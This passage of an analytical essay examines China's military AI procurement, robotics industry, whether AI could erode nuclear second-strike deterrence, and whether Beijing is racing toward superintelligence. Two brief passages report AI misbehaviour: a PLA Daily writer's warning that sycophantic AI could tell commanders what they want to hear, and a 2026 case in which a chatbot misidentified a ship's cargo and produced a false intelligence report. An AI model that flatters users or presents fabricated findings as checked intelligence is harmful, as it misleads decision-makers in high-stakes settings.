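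Secret contracts could be far larger, and the price of a fighter or missile may include AI that does not appear in a separate contract, so the public figures cannot rule out a huge effort. They show steady, broad experimentation, but on their own they do not support the idea that China is pursuing military AI at almost any cost.

### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop this kind of technology, so the PLA also turns to civilian firms. This policy, called military-civil fusion (军民融合), aims to let the armed forces draw on the whole economy's technology and talent. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi made it a central part of his defence policy. It partly reverses Deng Xiaoping's 1978 programme, which had arms factories make civilian goods to help the economy. Officials have used the phrase less in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues think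 the policy's aims have not changed.

The policy may be having some effect. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. State-owned arms groups and defence-linked institutes still dominate the list of top suppliers. McFaul and colleagues do not credit the policy for these companies' share, since a military that wanted AI would probably have gone to the firms that make it anyway. The newest start-ups also still face a barrier, because many of the requests in the later study were open only to companies at least three years old.

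### What it has shown and fielded

The PLA displayed much of its unmanned equipment at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. The PLA also has four-legged robots that Chinese reporters call "robotic wolves". Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) argue in *China's War Wolves* that these robots are more than propaganda props and are a clear case of a commercial product becoming a weapon.

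A driverless vehicle may use very little AI, since someone may be steering it remotely or it may be following a preprogrammed route. Spectators at a parade cannot tell whether AI is controlling it. Stokes judged in February 2024 that none of China's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI. That judgement is now almost three years old, and China's military has since said that it uses AI on several weapon platforms, including unmanned ones. The military has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how much the AI does.

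Reuters had the same difficulty when it examined hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records, and could not establish whether all the products had been built (Reuters, carried by the Taipei Times, 2025). We can be fairly confident that the PLA owns many kinds of unmanned machine and is testing AI for almost every military task. There is much less evidence that it could use AI to run the whole kill chain against an enemy who was jamming and deceiving it.

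### The obstacles Chinese writers name

Chinese military writers are often frank about these problems. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed technical obstacles. PLA staff wrote 20 of them, and defence-industry engineers and civilian academics wrote most of the rest. A majority thought the United States was ahead.

They worried a great deal about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has almost no combat records to train AI on. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, and a model trained on them might fail in a war. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy still kept some data on paper. Wang and colleagues found similar complaints about scarce data in the articles from 2024 and 2025, so the problem has persisted through several generations of AI models.

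Many authors also distrusted the machines' advice. An officer who cannot see why a system recommends a strike may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. More recently, a PLA Daily writer described sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, as a "severe threat", the South China Morning Post reports. A sycophantic system might tell a commander who already favours an attack that the attack will succeed.

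Communications and sensors are weak points too. Drones produce more video than military data links can carry, and some of those links are old and fragile. China's sensor industry makes a wide range of products, but one of the industry's leaders rated their quality well below the best foreign ones.

Most of these articles predate the US export controls of October 2022, which made chips a greater concern. Reuters found that the PLA and its affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips, including models under US controls. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. These requests show what the PLA prefers, but not how many American chips it gets or how well it could manage with Chinese ones.

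The US military has several of the same problems, especially hacking, jamming and untrustworthy AI. The lack of combat experience is more specific to China, and some Chinese officers hope AI will make up for it. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, warns that this hope may hide deeper weaknesses in training, campaign planning and cooperation between the army, navy and air force.

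### Commanders, purges and bad data

PLA Daily's writers insist that AI must not replace commanders. At the end of 2024 they wrote that "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword and found that the number giving a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI at all rose slightly more slowly.

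Xi has been removing commanders. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. By August, when Lim was writing, only Xi and one other man remained on the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces and normally has seven members. The other man had built his career investigating misconduct and had never commanded troops in the field.

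Lim argues that the purges could also corrupt the data on which military AI depends. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report that his unit is ready for war when it isn't, and software that learns from such reports will repeat the error in output that looks precise. The risk is greatest for systems that advise on strategy or supplies, while false reports would barely affect a program that finds submarines from sonar recordings. Lim shows that officers have an incentive to lie and that new military regulations warn against "fabricated training results", but gives no example of an AI system that went wrong for this reason.

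Xi's purges have left the army's top posts empty for months, which makes sense if he cares more about its loyalty than its readiness for an early war. Or he may expect a war and want to remove generals he considers corrupt or incompetent before it starts.

Military writers seem less concerned about losing control of AI than Xi was in his Shanghai speech. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of uncontrolled AI or accidental escalation in the articles they reviewed. Bresnick found much more of both in an earlier sample, perhaps because it included many authors outside the PLA. If the later sample is representative, the officers who would use AI in a war do not yet write much about these risks.

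### Industrial robots and drones

China's lead in robotics is much easier to measure. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body in Frankfurt, counts new robots in factories every year. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, gives these figures for 2025:

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
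| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots, about nine times as many as the United States. It also has several times as many factory workers, so the difference per worker is much smaller. Despite the government's push for self-reliance, Chinese companies' share of the robots installed in China fell from 57% to 55% in one year. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations from foreign suppliers grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese ones.

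Most of these machines are arms that are bolted to a factory floor and weld, sort or assemble the same parts all day, so they have little in common with a robot soldier.

Drones are closer to military use. In early 2024, Stokes described China as the world's largest exporter of military drones, with a sophisticated commercial industry that was world-class at flying drones in swarms. But a country can export many drones without knowing how to use them well in its own wars.

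### Humanoid robots and their American chips

The government's larger ambition is embodied AI, meaning robots that decide for themselves what to do. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study by the Berlin institute MERICS, describes the policies behind it. A state venture fund and three regional funds have 1 trillion yuan to invest over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies. The industry ministry has a committee writing standards for humanoid robots, and some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. Large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei collect data for training robots.

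China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, around 90% of the world total. It makes far more industrial robots, 556,000 a year. Most of the humanoids went to laboratories, training centres and trials in factories and warehouses. The founder of UBTech, a leading maker, said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. The robots that dance or kickbox in company videos are usually following a program or being controlled by an operator off camera.

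Humanoid robots are also too expensive. A Chinese model costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Analysts at Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimate that a humanoid would pay for itself at 160,000 yuan, which is two years of a worker's wages. If it did only half a worker's job, the price would have to fall to about 80,000 yuan, unless it worked much longer hours. About 150 Chinese companies are making humanoids anyway, and a government planner has publicly warned of overcapacity.

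Chinese companies are strongest in hardware. Carmakers already buy batteries, motors, cameras and laser sensors for electric vehicles, and can put many of the same parts into robots. But most major robot companies depend in some way on Nvidia. Its Jetson computers sit inside the robots and process sensor data, and its Isaac software lets engineers train robots in simulation before running them in the real world. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the newest Jetson model.

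US export controls have focused on data-centre chips and mostly do not cover these robot computers. MERICS warns that this could change as the chips become more powerful. Washington could therefore slow China's robot industry in a way it could not slow its battery industry, for example, but restrictions would give Chinese companies even more reason to develop replacements.

### An ageing workforce or military need?

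One common explanation for the robotics drive is that China is running out of workers. Xinhua, summarising IFR's report, expects demographic change and labour shortages to keep demand for robots growing. Another is that Beijing wants robots for war and is using civilian industry to get them.

Demographics are a reasonable long-run explanation for China's adoption of robots, but not a complete one. Carmakers in China installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and metal and machinery firms installed 44% more. The population does not age fast enough to cause such increases in one year. Youth unemployment is also high, and MERICS cites studies forecasting that AI will destroy Chinese jobs faster than it creates them. China's planning agency has reassured people that AI will "empower" rather than replace them, which suggests that the government is worried about job losses as well as a shortage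 of workers.

Replacing missing workers is only one of China's aims for robotics, and probably not the most urgent one today. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the 15th Five-Year Plan as placing robotics at the centre of the industrial system and making robots a main driver of growth. MERICS finds officials promoting embodied AI to modernise factories, improve health care, look after the elderly and increase consumer spending. They also want to keep whole supply chains inside China.

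Military need appears mainly in military texts, such as the passage on unmanned combat forces in Xi's 2022 report to the Party Congress. MERICS thinks the state's military and policing aims help the robot industry, even though many of the companies try to keep their distance from such work. Officials might deliberately leave military aims out of civilian documents, so the omission doesn't prove there are none. But the factories buying most of the robots make electronics, cars and machinery, and they would have commercial reasons to buy them even without military demand. The most likely explanation is that economic aims drive most of the spending and the PLA takes what it can use.

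### From factory output to military strength

China can use some of its civilian products in war almost unchanged. The batteries, motors and cameras in an electric car or a delivery drone are similar to those in a small military drone. A four-legged robot that inspects power stations can carry a camera for soldiers, or a gun. The war in Ukraine has shown that large numbers of cheap machines are useful in themselves, and a country with huge factories can replace its losses quickly. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), finds that the PLA has developed unmanned systems after observing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East.

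Civilian drone communications are harder to adapt for military use. Hundreds of drones can fly together in a light show because nobody is trying to stop them, but in a war the enemy would jam their radio links, attack the satellites they navigate by and try to take control of them. The PLA has been asking companies for ways to keep swarms connected and resist jamming, which suggests that it does not consider these problems solved.

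Soldiers also have to know how to use the machines. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) describes a May 2026 PLA Daily article, whose author warned that some troops might lack the training to operate new unmanned weapons and had limited trust in them. Without better integration, the author wrote, "even advanced equipment may fail to deliver its operational advantages". ISW also thinks that institutional inertia slows the PLA's learning from foreign wars, though it says the Chinese approach may prove better over time. Building more factories will not produce doctrine (an army's shared understanding of how to fight) or officers who will tell their superiors that a plan is failing.

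The importance of China's factories in a war would therefore depend on how long it lasted. In the first weeks, each side would fight with the weapons and trained crews it already had. Over several years, China's ability to build more machines could be a very large advantage, but it could also run short of foreign parts. According to MERICS, one German and two Japanese companies supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement, and a war over Taiwan could easily cut off all three.

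## Is AI like nuclear weapons, and could it undermine them?

### The precedent of China's own bomb

China's leaders have said that the country could not do without another technology, the atomic bomb. In 1956 Mao Zedong told colleagues that China needed it to stop other countries from bullying it. He and the other leaders had started the programme in 1955, during a crisis over islands in the Taiwan Strait. American officials had already hinted at nuclear attacks on China during the Korean War. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its experts in 1960, so China soon had two nuclear-armed enemies.

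China kept working on the bomb through the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. Chinese writers call the effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), although 弹 can also mean a missile, and missiles were a large part of the work. A government that keeps funding a bomb during a famine is acting on the full survival argument, that the weapon is worth almost any sacrifice.

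China's leaders wanted nuclear weapons for status as well as survival. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) quotes Mao complaining in 1964 that imperialist countries "look down upon us because we don't have atomic bombs". Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China would not have counted as a major power.

Some Chinese scientists now want the same treatment for AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, called AGI the equivalent of an atomic bomb in information technology and asked the state to raise it to the level of a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. The proposal went to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises on policy but does not make it, and Zhu's own institute would presumably benefit. Americans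 who call for an AI Manhattan Project make much the same argument, that a state can reach a goal by concentrating its money and scientists on it.

China's nuclear weapons program is a weaker precedent for AGI than it looks. When it began, the United States and the Soviet Union had already exploded nuclear weapons, so Chinese scientists knew that a bomb was possible and would know at once if theirs had worked. There is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. The bomb also had only one customer, the state, and never had to earn money.

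China also came late to nuclear weapons, testing its first bomb 19 years after the United States. It then kept a small arsenal for decades because its leaders thought that being able to retaliate was enough. This history supports the claim that a state may need a decisive technology, but gives little support to the claim that the state must have it first or have the most of it.

### How far the comparison goes

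*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also find large differences, several of which affect the survival argument.

Because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than one kind of weapon, most of the scholars in the review do not think AI competition as a whole is an arms race, though they accept there could be one in military AI. A country that is behind in AI is somewhat worse at many things, rather than missing one specific capability as a country without nuclear weapons is, so it is much harder to say at what point its disadvantage becomes fatal.

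Nuclear weapons are also easier to count than AI models. They require uranium or plutonium, special factories and launchers, which inspectors and satellites can often find. An AI model is a set of files, so some researchers propose counting the advanced chips that train and run the models instead. But chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect than uranium. A stolen model, unlike a stolen warhead, can also be copied, and the thief can run as many copies as their computers allow.

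Governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret, while companies build frontier AI and sell it to the public. But even the Manhattan Project's security failed to keep out Soviet spies, Toby Ord found in a study that Hatz summarises. Ord concluded that even if AI laboratories were as well guarded as Los Alamos, where Americans designed the bomb, their key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, any country would find it hard to keep a long lead.

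The last difference is in how states use the two technologies. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while armed forces use AI every day. A lead in AI is therefore worth something in peacetime, but it does not deter an invader as a nuclear arsenal does. (Some strategists have tried to construct an equivalent, in which each side could sabotage the other's AI projects.)

Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and helps policymakers avoid repeating policies that failed. The analogy cannot show whether AI decides national survival. AI could do so most directly by making nuclear weapons easier to destroy, since those weapons now protect China, Russia and the United States from invasion.

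### How AI might weaken a second strike

To take away a rival's second-strike capability, an attacker would have to destroy almost every missile within minutes and stop the few that were left. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines what this would take and where AI could help.

China and Russia keep some of their missiles on trucks, which they can scatter across the country in a crisis. Radar satellites can photograph the ground at night and through cloud, but an attacker must then find a few dozen trucks in an enormous number of images and track them until its missiles arrive. AI is good at this kind of work. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview with two sceptics, accepts that AI could plausibly recognise mobile launchers and combine data from many sensors to track submarines.

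Submarines are harder to find because radio waves and light do not travel far in seawater. But in some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Pimpale adds that in clear weather, certain satellite lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. Both methods detect a submarine only briefly, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each one. Today's drones are not good enough at operating alone to do this.

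Missile defence would deal with whatever survived. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors already in orbit. The United States considered a similar system called Brilliant Pebbles in the 1980s but gave it up because of the cost. It is now pursuing the idea again as part of the Golden Dome missile shield.

An attacker could also target the people and computers that give the order to fire. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing when their sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack such a system outright, but thinks that software flaws found by AI could delay it or make its operators doubt what they see. Missiles fired on a low path from nearby submarines can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave the operators little time to respond.

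### How good would a first strike have to be?

Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of surviving launchers is then 100(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
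| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even an attacker with a 95% success rate should expect five nuclear missiles in return. At 99%, there is still a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives. In the table, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% hardly helps the attacker, but raising it from 95% to 99% makes destroying every launcher about 60 times as likely.

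Missile defence has the same effect as a better strike. If a strike destroys 95% of launchers and interceptors stop 80% of the missiles fired by the rest, each launcher has only a 1% chance of getting a warhead through (0.05 × 0.2). The attacker therefore has the same odds as one that destroys 99% of launchers and has no missile defence.

The calculation depends heavily on the launchers' fates being independent, which is unlikely. All the launchers might use the same radio, for example. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has secretly learned to trace that radio and will destroy every launcher, and that otherwise each launcher has about a 94.4% chance of being destroyed. The average chance of destruction is still 95%, and the expected number of survivors is still five. But the chance that none survives is now about 10%, instead of 0.6%.

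A shared weakness can hurt the attacker too. Tracking software might work perfectly 99 times out of 100, and then fall for the defender's decoys the other time and miss every missile. Its average success rate is 99% and the expected number of survivors is one, as in the table, but the attacker faces a 1% chance that all 100 missiles survive and can be fired back.

No attacker would know the true value of *p*, or which weaknesses were shared, because nobody has ever tried to disarm a large nuclear power.

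### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon emphasizes this uncertainty in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, and before 1945 a country like that would have been helpless against a determined great power. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though America has thousands more warheads. He thinks this would still be true if AI made the American economy several times larger.

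Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it is willing to run. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, and a government fighting for its existence will usually care more than the one attacking it.

AI could upset this only if it removed the weaker side's ability to bid, and Fearon expects the weaker side to find ways to prevent that. The weaker side could build decoys or disconnect its nuclear command network from every outside computer. Its generals could choose plans by tossing coins in private, which no intelligence could predict without seeing the coins. If the enemy had a perfect missile shield, the weaker side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along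 drug-trafficking routes.

Fearon also doubts that an attacker could ever be confident enough to strike. An enormous number of things would have to go right in a single disarming attack, and no one could rehearse it against the real enemy. AI might produce better simulations, but the attacker would have no data to check them against. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data is too complex a problem for any computer to solve.

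Fearon admits that he has no answer to some imaginable threats, such as an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he thinks that if we assume AI could do anything, there is also little reason to race for it, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

Fearon thinks a world in which states hide nuclear bombs in each other's cities would be much more dangerous than today's, even if nobody dared to invade. He accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new arms races, and he worries more that AI will help terrorists and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. But he rejects the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain a military lead large enough to justify panic.

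### The reply: AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale's answer to this kind of argument is that a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but cost has prevented it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. The country that was behind in AI could add missiles, but its rival could add interceptors more cheaply.

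Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. Most of this money pays for office work that AI might take over.

The figures are not enough to support the conclusion. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would be 31% to 51% of the total, so the companies' costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would also require much cheaper parts. That may be possible for some parts. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and reaching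 the price in Pimpale's example would require a hundredfold fall.

A better reply to Fearon concerns speed. In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next, and estimates that it could break out two to five years after gaining a large enough lead. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons only temporarily protect a state without comparable AI. Fearon lists many countermeasures, but a government has to notice the danger and build them in time.

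On the evidence so far, Fearon's argument is the stronger one for current and likely near-term AI. The attacker needs new satellites, drones and interceptors to work together almost perfectly on the first attempt, while the defender needs only a few warheads to get through by any route. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would also be hard to hide, so the defender would have warning. The conclusion is much less certain if AI can speed up research and manufacturing many times over, a condition that the idea of a decisive strategic advantage also depends on.

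A strike that could never work might still be dangerous if people believed it would. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A government that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack while it still could, but it would more probably build more missiles. If it had 400 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one would have less than a 2% chance of destroying them all, again assuming independence.

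### China's growing arsenal

China is building more missiles. It does not publish the size of its arsenal, so the figures are foreign estimates. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025. The Pentagon's estimate rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in its December 2025 report, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 in their military stockpiles, not counting retired warheads.

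Foreign experts disagree about the reason. One group thinks China is protecting its second strike against improved American missile defences, more accurate American nuclear and conventional missiles, and better American satellite surveillance. The other thinks China wants to change the balance of power in Asia and may be moving toward a more aggressive strategy that relies more on using nuclear weapons first.

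Zhao finds both explanations incomplete, and has four objections to the idea that American weapons are the main cause:

- The United States improved its forces gradually. China did not rush to expand when Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983, or when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.
- China has built three large fields of missile silos at once, but silos are not the cheapest way to beat missile defences. Russia, which had the same worry, developed unusual delivery systems instead.
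- Senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were saying shortly before the discovery of the silos that China's deterrent was still largely credible.
- The government denied a major expansion, and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. If American weapons had been the reason, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington.

Zhao thinks the main cause is political. Xi came to see the United States as an existential threat and believes that a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China's rise and political system. Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status. Zhao describes Xi as both afraid and ambitious, and says Xi has let the military expand with little outside scrutiny, so the new forces may not fit any single plan.

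These objections are not conclusive. Silos help against a first strike, as Zhao accepts, because the attacker must hit each one. Governments often conceal military programmes whatever their purpose. But Zhao's account is useful for step 3 of the survival argument, because it describes a Chinese leader who seems to connect nuclear weapons with survival, although the threat is partly to the Party's rule.

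AI probably did not start China's nuclear build-up. Foreign researchers found the silo fields in satellite photographs in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the planning must have begun earlier. But AI could give China a reason to continue if its planners come to expect American AI to find their missile trucks and submarines.

### AI in nuclear command

Zhao also reports growing Chinese interest in launching under attack, which would leave Xi only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. AI could help by comparing data from radars and satellites faster than any officer and recommending a response. But people under pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation (automation bias), and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

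Horowitz (2026), writing in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed. If this is right, an American effort to make Chinese missiles vulnerable could push Beijing to automate more, and a larger Chinese arsenal could make automation less tempting. The argument is a forecast, though, because nuclear-armed states have had little time to use AI in this way and reveal almost nothing about it.

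Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not.

The statement was easy to agree to, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to make that decision. Each government gave it one sentence in its account of the meeting, with no definitions or provision for inspections. It also covers only the final decision. AI could still detect the supposed attack, estimate its size and draft the leader's options, while the leader formally remained in control.

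Biden left office two months later. The next known step came in May 2026, when the two countries' leaders met in Beijing and agreed to open talks between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Officials could use the talks to define what human control means in practice, but agreeing to talk does not make the 2024 sentence binding.

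Little is publicly known about how either country already uses AI in its nuclear forces. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo that hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. Such use could range from summarising maintenance records to analysing warning data, and the memo is not evidence that AI plays a part in launch decisions.

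### The Chinese ship

AI contributed to a dangerous mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, though no launch order was involved. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report circulated internally that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

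According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Readers saw a familiar format and apparently took the contents for ordinary, checked intelligence.

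Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. According to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to begin, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

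*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the account rests on four anonymous sources and that US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond when asked about it. One of the sources said that the false report "almost started a war". Biddle's commentary in The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), goes further and treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction.

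Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but several more things would have had to go wrong before it led to a nuclear war. In a fairly close precedent from 1993, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, a mistake analysts made without any help from AI. American forces followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found none of them. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting.

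AI made the mistake of 2026 easier to commit and harder to notice. One analyst could produce a finished report without the colleagues who might once have questioned it, and Schuler notes that the US military has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. The 2024 statement would not have helped, because no one was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and people were in control throughout. An analyst asked the questions, officers planned the boarding, and officials stopped it once they checked the claim's source.

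## Is China trying to be first to build superintelligence?

A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival would require AI far beyond anything that exists today. The survival argument is most urgent if China is trying to build such a system first. The American journalist Derek Thompson often hears a version of this argument from people who worry about AI safety. They say the United States ought to slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson writes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that many people in the industry who defend American strategy this way begin by admitting that they are not China experts.

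### What would count as evidence

Crash programmes leave traces. When the United States and later China built atomic bombs, each government took charge of the scarce materials, paid whatever the work cost, hid it and pressed for speed. A Chinese government racing to superintelligence would probably do several of these things:

- take control of advanced chips and concentrate them on one or a few training projects
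- aim state money at the largest general-purpose models, ahead of factories, robots and applications
- keep methods and finished models secret
- set deadlines, and speak of coming second as a disaster
- push companies to put research on more capable models ahead of products

The United States would fail much of this test too. Its government has not pooled the country's chips, but American companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence and spend accordingly. Chinese companies could likewise be racing to build it even if their government isn't, so the evidence about each has to be assessed separately.

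### Who controls the chips

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips working together, and China's are spread among Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei, the state telecom companies and many local governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds no concerted government move to centralise them, and says centralising them would be necessary for a serious state-led effort to build AGI as Silicon Valley understands it.

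Chinese planners care about computing power, which VandeHei notes has a full chapter in the 15th Five-Year Plan. But their policies are mostly meant to make computing available to more users, whereas a state preparing one enormous training run would concentrate most of its computing on that run. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke describe the policies in The Wire China as increasing the supply of computing and data to firms of every size.

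A shortage of chips, not electricity, holds China back. Colin Kahl estimates that the United States has about five times as many chips as China. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years, VandeHei reports.

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that his administration would ease that shortage by approving exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts. Chinese officials discouraged or held up purchases, largely to protect demand for domestic chips. That was reasonable if Beijing expected a contest lasting decades and feared that Washington might cut off the supply again. But if it had expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought that the first to build it would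 rule the world, it should have bought every chip it could get.

### How much money, and for what

The United States spends far more on AI than China does. Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Some of that will pay for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI over three years.

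Private investment understates the Chinese total because the state pays for so much. Bank of America's analysts forecast in 2025 that the Chinese government would account for up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that year's capital spending on AI. There are also several large pools of state money:

| Source of money | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan | chips and chipmaking equipment |
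| National AI industry fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | AI companies |
| Bank of China programme (2025) | at least 1 trillion yuan over five years | loans and other finance across the AI supply chain |
| State venture and regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | robotics and other new technologies |

These sums are large enough to be evidence that Beijing cares about AI, but most of the state's money is for building a supply chain that foreigners can't interrupt. Only the smallest of the four sums goes mainly to AI companies, and its 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) must cover many of them over several years. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer, while Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, raised around $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing.

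Dollar figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. Engineers cost less in China, and a company several months behind can read about methods that the leaders paid to discover. VandeHei notes that Chinese developers have kept fairly close to the American ones on a fraction of the investment. A small budget therefore doesn't prove a small ambition, though it does make it harder to build superintelligence first.

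### Open models and closed borders

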